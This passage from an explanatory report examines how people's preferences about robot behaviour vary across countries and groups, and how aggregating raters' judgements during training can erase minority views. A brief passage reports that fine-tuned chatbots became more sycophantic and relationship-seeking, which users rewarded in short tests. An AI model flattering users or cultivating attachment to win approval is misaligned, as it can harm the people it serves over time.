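The details of a scenario often mattered more than the country. In the bathroom case, whether the emergency was a fire or a burst pipe accounted for 10.3% of the variation, while country accounted for 3.9% in the ratings of barging in. Chinese participants rated giving an honest opinion of an outfit 5.61 if it belonged to a stranger and 4.20 if it belonged to a friend. That difference is about twice the gap between the two countries. Among the Americans, the relationship had no significant effect. A designer who learned only that Chinese users prefer tact would wrongly expect them to prefer it with strangers too.

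The largest gap between the American and Chinese participants was in a dinner party scenario, where the robot overhears that a guest may be allergic to an ingredient in a dish. It can interrupt and tell everyone, quietly tell the owner, or do nothing because of table manners. Both groups preferred telling the owner, but the Americans gave doing nothing a mean rating of 1.66, while the Chinese participants gave it 4.21. Country accounts for 39% of the variation in these ratings. The American ratings are bunched at the bottom of the scale, so the overlap formula that assumes equal spread does not fit. Calculated with each group's actual spread, the overlap is only about a third.

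Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may agree that a robot should interrupt dinner to prevent serious harm, but disagree about how likely the harm is. An engineer could address that disagreement by giving the robot accurate medical information. The survey didn't ask participants how dangerous they thought the dish was, so it is unclear whether they disagreed about the danger or whether Chinese participants put manners ahead of a guest's safety.

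### Why a national average predicts an individual poorly

Suppose five people in country A rate barging in at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and five in country B rate it at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The averages are 5 and 4, and the average of all ten is 4.5. To measure the total variation, take each person's distance from 4.5, square it and add up the results, which gives 22.5. Now do the same with each person's distance from the average of their own country. Each country contributes 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4, so the sum is 20. This is the variation within countries. The remaining 2.5 is the variation between them:

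22.5 (total) = 20 (within countries) + 2.5 (between countries)

Country therefore accounts for 2.5 ÷ 22.5, or 11%, of the variation. That is slightly more than for the tactful answer about the outfit.

Without knowing a person's country, the best guess of their rating is 4.5, with a typical error (root mean square) of 1.5 points. Knowing the country, and so guessing 5 for A or 4 for B, reduces that error only to 1.41. Of the 25 possible pairs with one person from each country, the person from A gives the higher rating in 15, the person from B in 6, and the two agree in 4. A robot that assumed everyone in A was keener on barging in than everyone in B would be wrong about 10 of those pairs.

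The real bathroom ratings are even harder to predict from the country. Knowing whether a participant is American or Chinese reduces the typical error from about 1.96 points to 1.92. More than 96% of the variation is between people in the same country.

Some of that 96% may reflect participants' uncertainty about their own answers rather than disagreement between them. Li and colleagues asked for each rating only once, so if a participant would answer 4 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, that inconsistency counts as variation within the country. Differences between countries would then make up more than 3.9% of the stable variation. Researchers would have to ask the same people again to separate uncertainty from disagreement.

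Differences between countries can matter to a manufacturer even when they explain only a small share of the variance. A company that has to choose one default for each country needs to know which action more people prefer, and a modest shift in opinion can change that. Suppose 53% of people in one country and 47% in another want the robot to barge in. Country would account for less than half a per cent of the variation in their choices, but following the majority would give the two countries opposite defaults, each against the wishes of almost half the population. In China, where the ratings for barging in and knocking were close and widely spread, either default would probably displease many owners.

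### Blame in Japan and the United States

People also judge robots after something has gone wrong. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared these judgements in Japan and the United States, and kept them separate from judgements about what a robot should do.

Participants in their second experiment read about a runaway train in a coal mine. Either a human repairman or an advanced repair robot could save four miners by opening a chute, but a fifth miner would fall through it and die. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had done, and used a slider to rate how much blame he or it deserved. After exclusions, the analysis covered 712 students in Japan and 422 people in the United States recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk.

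The countries differed on whether opening the chute was more permissible for a robot than for a human. In the United States, 54.8% of participants would have allowed the robot to open it and 56.8% would have allowed the human to, which is nearly the same. In Japan, the figures were 50.6% and 39.7%. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this kind of difference. They reasoned that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which makes it harder to accept one person sacrificing another, while a robot has no such ties. However, their first experiment, which used a different version of the dilemma, did not support the prediction. Japanese participants were again more permissive towards the robot, but earlier American results were in the same direction.

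Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. People blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute (42.4 and 41.2 points), but blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7 points, compared with 14.3 for the human). Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people forgive a person for hesitating to kill someone because they can imagine the reasons, but do not extend the same understanding to a machine.

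Americans gave more blame overall, averaging 36.5 compared with 26.6, although the two countries shared a pattern. Data from either country could therefore help show whether a robot that fails to act will attract more blame than a person. The amount of blame would depend on the country and also on the individual, since standard deviations were around 30 points.

The evidence for agreement is weak in places. In the American sample alone, blame did not differ significantly between an inactive robot and an inactive human, although earlier American studies had found a difference. The researchers did find a clear difference of nearly 17 points in both countries among participants who thought it was permissible to act.

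The analysis also excluded everyone who refused to treat the robot as a target of moral judgement, for example because it only follows its program. In the robot condition, 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese refused, so the countries differed on whether a robot can be judged at all. The similar blame patterns come only from the participants who accepted that it can.

### A cleaning robot in Germany and Japan

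Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, ran an online survey about chance encounters with a public robot. They showed participants a picture of an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre high and described meeting it. After two attention checks, 345 people remained, 176 in Germany and 169 in Japan. Their ages ranged from 18 to over 75, a much wider range than in most student samples.

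For the main question, people rated from 1 to 7 whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city. The German mean was 5.74 and the Japanese mean 5.44, with standard deviations of 1.52 and 1.25. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). By the formula above, the two groups' answers overlap by about 91%, and country accounts for roughly 1% of the variation.

Zeng and colleagues compared the countries on 21 measures. Even if the countries did not really differ, about one of the 21 tests would be expected to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result on acceptance could easily be due to chance. The evidence for some other differences is much stronger. Japanese participants reported more fear and felt more threatened by the robot physically, emotionally and mentally. For emotional threat, the means were 3.19 in Japan and 2.38 in Germany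 (p < 0.001). The countries did not differ significantly in perceived warmth, discomfort, anger, usefulness or interest, and the means for social norms were identical at 5.04.

The researchers also estimated which attitudes affect acceptance. In Germany, usefulness and interest increased it and anger reduced it. In Japan, trust and surprise increased it and fear reduced it. These results rely on a statistical model that infers causes from a single survey, so they are suggestions to test. If they are right, Germans and Japanese could accept a robot almost equally but stop accepting it for different reasons, the Germans when it stops being useful and the Japanese when it frightens them.

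Japan's popular reputation for being unusually fond of robots is little help in predicting how people there will answer a particular question about them. In the study by Komatsu and colleagues, Japanese participants found the mining robot more trustworthy than Americans did, but Zeng and colleagues found slightly less trust in Japan than in Germany. The two results don't contradict each other, because the robots and questions were different.

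### Age, gender, education and politics

Most variation lies within countries, so it would be useful to know which kinds of people differ from each other. The characteristics that surveys normally record have so far explained rather little of this variation, though some of the best-known data are poorly suited to testing how much they explain.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The rules were written and labelled by 137 crowd workers, of whom 89% identified as White and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. For each of 400 of the rules, the researchers collected labels from 50 workers and tested whether the labels varied with the workers' backgrounds.

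Women, people in cities, people with more education and people in states that vote Democratic expected slightly more agreement with a judgement of an action. For a change of one standard deviation in each characteristic, the coefficients were 0.104 for gender, 0.085 for living in a city, 0.075 for politics and 0.037 for education. Age had no significant effect. For how good or bad the action was, the table of results shows only education as significant, at 0.025, although the text of the paper also mentions gender and age.

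"Agreement" here is the worker's guess at how many other people would accept a judgement. A woman who expects 90% of people to condemn loud blenders may or may not condemn them herself. The label for good or bad reflects personal views even less, because Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe the judgement already contained in the rule. Two workers who disagreed about the blender should both have labelled its use as bad if the rule did. Small demographic differences in that label therefore show mainly that people from different backgrounds understood the rules in similar ways, not that they agreed with them.

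Forbes and colleagues measured workers' politics by the results of the last four national elections in the state where they lived, rather than by their own opinions. A conservative in California therefore counted as strongly Democratic. This blurs any real difference between conservatives and progressives, so the coefficient of 0.075 could well be too small.

A more recent study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring what people themselves prefer. Its 550 raters judged about 2,260 short dilemmas, with ten raters for each. One example is whether a manager who is afraid of layoffs should admit it to the team. Raters chose the better of two actions, one that expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and one that went against it.

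The researchers then calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that expressed the trait, and the rates were similar. Women and men both chose the assertive action 49% of the time. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. The largest gap between age groups was for empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that preferences are fairly stable across the groups they recorded.

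But these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences can cancel out. If 80% of younger raters and 20% of older ones would tell the manager to admit being afraid, and the percentages were reversed in a second dilemma about comforting a colleague, both groups would average 50% despite disagreeing sharply on each dilemma. A robot faces one situation at a time, so the average can hide the differences that matter for its behaviour.

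The dataset has too few ratings to check for this in individual dilemmas. People under 35 supplied about 16% of the ratings, which is fewer than two per dilemma. Raters from outside England and the United States supplied about 7%, and Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend a broader pool. The result is good evidence that women are not generally more inclined than men to recommend empathy, and that older people are not generally more inclined than younger people to recommend caution, but the groups may still disagree about particular cases.

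#### A hundred raters on the same conversations

A better design for that purpose has many raters from each group judge the same items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used this design to study chatbot safety, which matters for any robot that talks. In the part of the dataset they analyse, 104 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions on matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe in that rater's view.

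The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from each combination of age group and race or ethnicity. This makes the groups easier to compare than in a mostly White sample, but it means the overall percentages do not describe the American population. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, the groups were also somewhat uneven, with 25 White raters and 13 multiracial ones.

Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters disagreed a great deal, including within each group. Which group agreed most depends on the statistic. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. The two measures can rank groups differently because reliability statistics usually correct for chance agreement. Members of a group that calls almost everything safe will often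 choose the popular answer, even if they disagree about which few conversations are unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgements more than others, and that a diverse pool of raters disagrees more. They caution that disagreement can come from mistakes, a badly designed task or unclear items as well as from sincere differences. The single ratings in the bathroom survey have the same problem.

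In-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, also judged the conversations in the dataset. They disagreed with the majority of the crowd in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The conversations came from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot, so disagreement in ordinary use is probably lower. Even so, if a company hired a balanced pool of raters and then let its experts overrule them, the final labels could be very different from the raters' own. Someone's job can matter as much as their age or gender, but demographic tables rarely include it.

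### Disability and other small groups

None of these three sources on differences within countries compares disabled and non-disabled raters. Forbes and colleagues list gender, race, age, marital status, class, education and household among the characteristics of their workers, but not disability. Aroyo and colleagues limited their categories to keep recruitment manageable. Taubenfeld and colleagues break down their results only by nationality, age and gender.

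In the hallway scenario, Li and colleagues varied whether the approaching person was disabled. Participants in both countries were less willing to let the robot keep right when it met a disabled person than when it met a healthy adult. This shows how people think a robot should treat a disabled person, but not what disabled people want. Someone who follows the right-hand wall with a cane might want the robot to move aside, or might prefer that it stop and make a sound so that its position is clear.

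A low share of variance is no reason to leave such people out. Suppose one person in a hundred belongs to a group whose average rating of barging in is three points away from everyone else's, because its members can't hear a knock. If p is the group's share of the population and D is the difference between the averages, the variance between the groups is

p × (1 − p) × D²

With p = 0.01 and D = 3, this comes to 0.01 × 0.99 × 9, or about 0.09. The variance within the two countries in the bathroom survey was about 3.7, so membership of the group would account for only 2.4% of all variation. That is less than the difference between Americans and Chinese accounted for, even though the group's average differs from everyone else's by three points, half the length of the scale. A random sample of 300 people would contain about three members of the group, and their answers would move the overall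 average by 0.03 points.

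## How do the raters' views become the robot's behaviour?

A few dissenters in a sample of 300 shift an average slightly, but they usually don't change the result of a majority vote. Suppose 70% of raters want a home robot to knock before it enters an occupied bathroom in an emergency, and 30% want it to go straight in. A vote reduces these answers to the label "knock", and a model trained on that label cannot learn that 30% of the raters disagreed.

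Voting is one form of *aggregation*, the step that turns many judgements into one label, score or behaviour. Training a robot can involve several such steps, and some don't look like votes.

### Majority vote

When only a few people judge each question, chance also affects the label. RobotEQ used three raters for each action. If three people come at random from a population that favours knocking by 70 to 30, the probability that at least two of them favour it is

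0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

About 22% of such questions would therefore get the label "enter". The training data for many similar scenes would include both labels, so a model might learn something about the disagreement. With 101 raters per question, nearly every label would be "knock". Hiring more raters per question makes each label a more reliable record of the majority view, but the labels then contain less information about other views.

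Fang and colleagues tried to account for disagreement when scoring models on RobotEQ. One of their measures is the chance that a model's answer matches a randomly drawn rater's. If 70% of raters answer "knock" and 30% answer "enter", a model scores 0.7 for "knock" and 0.3 for "enter". A model that gave the two answers in the same proportions as the raters would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. The measure makes disputed questions count for less, but a model still scores highest by always giving the majority's answer, even though that leaves out the minority's view.

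Other work on robot manners has the same difficulty. *StARS* (2026), which applies methods from recommender systems to robots' social behaviour, warns that models trained on aggregated ratings may smooth over meaningful disagreement. Adding more raters does not solve this problem. *GRACE* (2024) describes an extension of MANNERS-DB with scores from 9,238 people for nine actions by three kinds of robot. If a model learns one average score per action from these people, it loses their differences, just as it would with ninety people.

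### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers who train a reward model usually assume that people choose between two options according to the Bradley-Terry model. Each option has a reward r, and

P(knock preferred to enter) = exp(r(knock)) ÷ [exp(r(knock)) + exp(r(enter))]

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. It equals the logarithm of the odds, so a 70 to 30 split gives ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. A 51 to 49 split gives 0.04 and a 90 to 10 split gives 2.2.

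At this stage the split can still be recovered, since a gap of 0.85 converts back to 70%. But the gap does not show what produced the split. It would be the same if 70 raters firmly wanted a knock and 30 firmly did not, or if all 100 were wavering and each would choose knocking seven times out of ten. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the raters' answers but does not reach the model. This often includes who the rater is.

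Next, developers adjust the main model so that its actions earn high rewards. They add a penalty for moving far from the *reference model*, the version they started with, because a model that chases rewards without restraint tends to exploit mistakes in the reward model. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the result of this procedure. If training works perfectly, the probability of an action is proportional to

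reference probability × exp(r ÷ β)

For two options, this simplifies to

odds of knocking = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1 ÷ β)

Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the reward model but are designed to reach the same solution. The table shows how often a robot would knock if 70% of raters wanted it to, at the three values of β that Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments.

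| β | Reference model knocks 50% of the time | Reference model knocks 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

If the reference model favours neither behaviour and β is 1, the robot's behaviour matches the split among raters. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so a 7 to 3 split becomes nearly 4,800 to 1, and the minority has practically no influence. A 51 to 49 split becomes about 60 to 40. With no penalty, the robot always follows the majority, even when the split is 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues call the disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same result for training without the penalty.

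The right-hand column shows the opposite problem. If the reference model learned from its original text to go straight in nine times out of ten, a strong penalty leaves the robot going straight in 79% of the time, although most raters wanted it to knock. The people who wrote that text then have more influence than the raters. Developers can reduce either group's influence by changing β, but this increases the other's. If the reference model never produces an action, such as calling through the door, that action's probability stays at zero however much the raters would have liked it.

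Lopsided reference models are common, at least for text. When Xiao and colleagues had the language model Llama-2-7B generate pairs of answers, the reference probabilities for the two were often close to 0% and 100%, while the reward model's were much more even. They suspect this is partly due to the length of the answers, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added word. The problem might be milder for a robot that chooses between two short commands.

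A robot's software may also take the action with the highest score instead of choosing at random according to the probabilities. The robot then always does what the majority preferred, however small the majority and whatever β was.

### When the raters differ from the population

So far the raters have had the same views as the target population. Now suppose that there are two groups. Group A supplies 80% of the raters but makes up only 40% of the population. In group A, 75% want the robot to knock, compared with 30% in group B. The share in favour of knocking is

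among raters: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 30% = 66%

in the population: 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 30% = 48%

The raters favour knocking by about two to one, while a narrow majority of the population would rather have the robot go in without knocking. If the reference model is equally likely to knock or go in, and β is 0.1, the trained robot knocks 99.9% of the time. Trained on a representative sample instead, it would knock 31% of the time. If the software always takes the highest-scoring action, the robot always knocks when trained on these raters and never knocks when trained on a representative sample.

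A less lopsided pool can have the same effect. The majority view switches once group A supplies more than about 44% of the raters, only slightly above its real share of 40%.

The damage looks small across the whole population, because a robot that always knocks suits 48% of people and one that always enters would suit 52%. It is much larger in group B, where knocking suits 30% and entering suits 70%. Developers could give more weight to group B's answers, but only if they had recorded which raters belonged to the group and knew its real share of the population.

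### More than two options

Real robots often have more than two possible actions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on comparisons from many unidentified people ranks these actions by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. An action's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another action. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit the data.

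The Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote when there are two options, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the robot can barge in, knock and then enter, or stay outside and call through the door. Suppose also that 60% of the raters rank barging in first, knocking second and calling last, while the other 40% rank knocking first, calling second and barging in last.

| Option | Preferred to barging in | Preferred to knocking | Preferred to calling | Average |
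|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barge in | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Knock, then enter | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Call from outside | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Knocking gets the highest reward, even though barging in is the first choice of 60% of raters. Knocking does well because every rater ranks it first or second, and some people would consider it a reasonable compromise. But if the developers had left out calling from outside, which was nobody's first choice, barging in would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some of the power over the robot's behaviour that seemed to belong to the raters.

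The Borda count can also reward dishonest answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended they would rather the robot called than knocked, the average for knocking would drop to 40% and the average for calling would rise to 50%, so barging in would win with 60%. A single rater in a large pool could hardly change the result this way, but an organised group might.

#### Strong and weak preferences

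Comparisons record which option a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Trained on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but it seriously harms the few who can't afford college without the grant.

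An invented example shows why more data would not help. Suppose 80% of students are wealthy and each student values an answer between 0 and 1. Wealthy students give 0.50 to an answer that mentions the grant and 0.55 to one that leaves it out. If poorer students give 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.58 with the grant and 0.46 without it, so the chatbot should mention it. If poorer students hardly care and give 0.55 and 0.50, the averages are 0.51 and 0.54, so it should leave the grant out. In both cases 80% of students prefer the answer without the grant. Since the comparisons are identical, no method trained on them alone could tell the two cases apart, however many were collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this.

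*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by comparing the average value of a method's choice with that of the best available choice. In the first version of the example, the best choice is worth about 1.26 times as much as the majority's choice (0.58 ÷ 0.46).

The loss does not always occur. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking will normally agree with the ranking by average value if people's values scatter around the average in the same way for every option. That condition is unlikely to hold for a bathroom door, where a short delay matters little to most people but being seen undressed could be very distressing for some. Giving more weight to intense preferences, however, could let people with extreme views dominate.

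### Experiments that changed the raters

The calculations show what could happen if groups differ enough. Experiments with chatbots give some idea of how much the choice of raters matters in practice.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial issues. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to the rater's profile.

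The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Palm 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Also compared with their overall ranks, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. The subject mattered too, since some models did well in conversations about controversial topics and badly in ordinary ones. People in different regions brought up different subjects, so part of the regional difference may come from what they discussed rather than how they judged the same answer.

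Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group of participants choose one model for everybody, and measured how well that model suited the others. They repeated this many times with random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the American population, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. A hundred men generally made a worse choice for the whole American sample than a hundred people drawn from all of it. A hundred white participants seemed to make slightly better choices for the population at large than a representative group did, but worse choices for people who were not white. A company that checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

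No choice of model could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside other models. The models date from 2023, so their rankings no longer matter, but the disagreement came partly from differences among the participants.

#### Training on different groups' ratings

PRISM's simulated panels chose between finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related questions, using a five-point scale for each of five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

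Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each side of a comparison.

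Training on women's ratings produced less toxic models than training on men's, a difference of 0.035 in the toxicity score. Training on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant and appeared only in the quality the raters had judged. Women's toxicity ratings, for instance, had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

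These effects are real but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. The choice of rating scale made a slightly larger difference than the raters' gender. Training on five-point ratings lowered the score by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for yes-or-no answers.

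The word "improved" also needs caution, because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but a lower score for emotional awareness on a model trained by Black participants reflects GPT-4o-mini's standard, and those participants might have preferred that model. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, so "women's ratings" are an average of differing views. Krippendorff's alpha within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

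### Ways to keep minority judgements

#### Keeping the whole range of ratings

The simplest alternative to a vote is to train on every rating. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity.

| Treatment of ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rating per answer | −0.146 |
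| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 ratings of only 1,761 answers. But averaging, which leaves one label per answer just as a majority vote does, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Requiring unanimity did worst. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so this rule discarded most of the data. Benchmarks that drop disputed cases, such as EgoNormia, do something similar.

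Even a model trained on every rating loses the raters' disagreement if it gives each action a single reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore developed a reward model that predicts a range of rewards. They tested it on data in which half the raters had looked for helpful answers and half for harmless ones, with no labels to show which was which. When they trained the model on each half separately, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in rewards for one half and 77% for the other. With the halves mixed, this fell to 53%, which suggests that something missing from the model's input was affecting the ratings.

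Developers can use the range of predicted rewards to avoid actions that some people would find very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its predicted rewards instead of the average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and the cautious version did so 13% of the time. The cautious version recognised helpful answers with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The hidden difference in this test was in the raters' instructions, not their backgrounds. Applied to disagreements between people, the rule gives those with the strongest objections something close to a veto. It also gives no clear answer when some people would be horrified if the robot walked in and others would be horrified if it waited.

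Xiao and colleagues instead changed the penalty so that a model reproduces the raters' split rather than exaggerating it. The pure form of the method made one language model almost incoherent. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300 because the model spread some probability over vast numbers of meaningless sentences. A second version applies the new penalty only to answers that are plausible under the reference model. With this version, their measure of mismatch fell by 29% in one model and 41% in another. In November 2026, papers still usually described such methods for chatbots. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for instance, combines predictions for several demographic groups into a distribution of opinion for the population.

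Reproducing a split in raters' views makes sense for a chatbot that recommends tea to some people and coffee to others, but it makes less sense for a robot deciding whether to knock on a bathroom door. If 70% of people want a knock and the robot knocks at random 70% of the time, it does what a person wants only 58% of the time. Always knocking would please 70% of people, and people would at least know what to expect.

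#### Separate models

Developers could also avoid aggregation altogether by training one reward model per user, but few owners will label hundreds of examples, and each additional model needs its own safety checks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use. American regulations require these devices to undergo software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every patient.

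The PREC method trains a small number of reward models and assigns each user to one of them. It first uses recorded movements, without any ratings, to learn what happens when the robot acts. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels and retraining each model, mainly on the labels of the users assigned to it. Other users' labels keep a small influence, so that a model with few assigned users doesn't depend entirely on a handful of labels.

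Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 users and four simulated walking robots. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short movements. With three or five reward models, PREC generally did better than either a single shared model or individual models, both on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. The individual models did badly because they had too little data. PREC's advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted up to 28% of the labels.

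However, the users were computer programs. Each one weighted three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy use, differently and labelled a movement good if the total passed a threshold. Real people could disagree about things other than these three qualities. Clusters also work best when a robot has one user with known preferences, as an exoskeleton does. A home robot would have to choose whose model to use when the owner, a guest and a carer are all in the hallway, and it would have no labels from the guest.

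Some evidence from real people suggests that separate models add little if the shared one had varied raters. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited participants in the PRISM study back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which. One had adapted to the participant's own earlier ratings, and another had learned from everybody's pooled ratings. Participants preferred these two to the others, which were an ordinary model and one given only a description of the participant. But the personal model was only marginally better than the pooled one.

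This may not carry over to robots. A chatbot learns something about its users from what they ask, and Kirk and colleagues note that a pooled model can learn which answers people prefer for particular kinds of questions. A robot outside a closed door gets no such hint from the person behind it. The study also found that fine-tuning made the chatbots more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded this behaviour in short tests, but it could harm them in the long run.

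#### Training for the worst-off group

If one robot must serve everyone, developers can choose the behaviour under which the worst-served group does best. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* what happens to a minority under a single reward model, by mixing two groups of simulated users with different tastes in chatbot answers and varying the proportions.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
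|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Accuracy is how often the reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a user would prefer. Even when the minority was half the size of the majority, accuracy for minority users was no better than guessing.

Their alternative learns a separate reward model for each group. During training, it repeatedly checks which group's reward is lowest and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the original chatbot's from each group's point of view. For one pair of groups, the new method won 57.5% and 60% of the comparisons. Ordinary training with a 10 to 1 mix of the groups won 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. The majority did no worse under the new method in this case, but GPT-4 had simulated the users as well as judging the answers.

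Some of the preferences were also compatible. In another experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, but a robot cannot satisfy both people who want it to knock before entering and people who want it to enter without knocking.

The two groups from the earlier calculation show what the rule does when people really disagree. Knocking suits 75% of group A and 30% of group B, while entering suits 25% of group A and 70% of group B. In the worse-served group, knocking suits 30% and entering suits 25%, so the rule selects knocking, even though 52% of the population would rather the robot entered. If the robot may choose at random, the best solution under the rule is to knock half the time, which suits 50% of each group, though few people would want a robot to act at random outside the bathroom.

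Group sizes play no part in this calculation. This protects small groups and makes a skewed pool less harmful, provided the pool contains enough people from each group. But the result depends heavily on how developers define the groups, because splitting off a few people with unusual views can change which group is worst off. Bradley-Terry rewards are also meaningful only as differences, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit its answers equally well but could stop that group from being the worst off. Developers have to decide how to compare one group's rewards with another's, and they can't work this out from the ratings.

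### Evidence from robots

All the experiments with real raters in the last two sections used chatbots. PREC applies to robots, but its users and robots were simulated. The formulas hold for any set of actions, so a skewed pool can reverse a robot's behaviour in the same way as a chatbot's. How often this happens depends on how strongly groups disagree about what robots do, and the differences that Ali and colleagues measured in chatbot answers are a poor guide to that disagreement.

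When researchers train robots on human preferences, they often use few people. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of robot movements, so each stood in for about a fifth of the population. Their taste mattered even in this technical task. The researchers showed them each movement's official score to help with close calls, but in some comparisons most volunteers chose the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The 42 participants in the preference study for *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) were students at one university, and the oldest was 32.

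None of these robot studies trained the same robot on ratings from different groups of people and compared the results. A fairly simple experiment would be to ask students and retired people to rate the same recordings of a robot at a closed door, train one copy of the robot on each group's ratings, and count how often each copy knocks.

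## Why can a small pilot not stand in for a population?

A laboratory comparing students' and retired people's views of a robot at a closed door would probably begin with a pilot, a small first study at one site with people who are easy to recruit. Suppose 24 people watch a recording of the robot knocking and then going in, and about 60% approve. The approval rate among everyone who will live with the robot could be very different, for several unrelated reasons, and a bigger pilot of the same kind would deal with only some of them.

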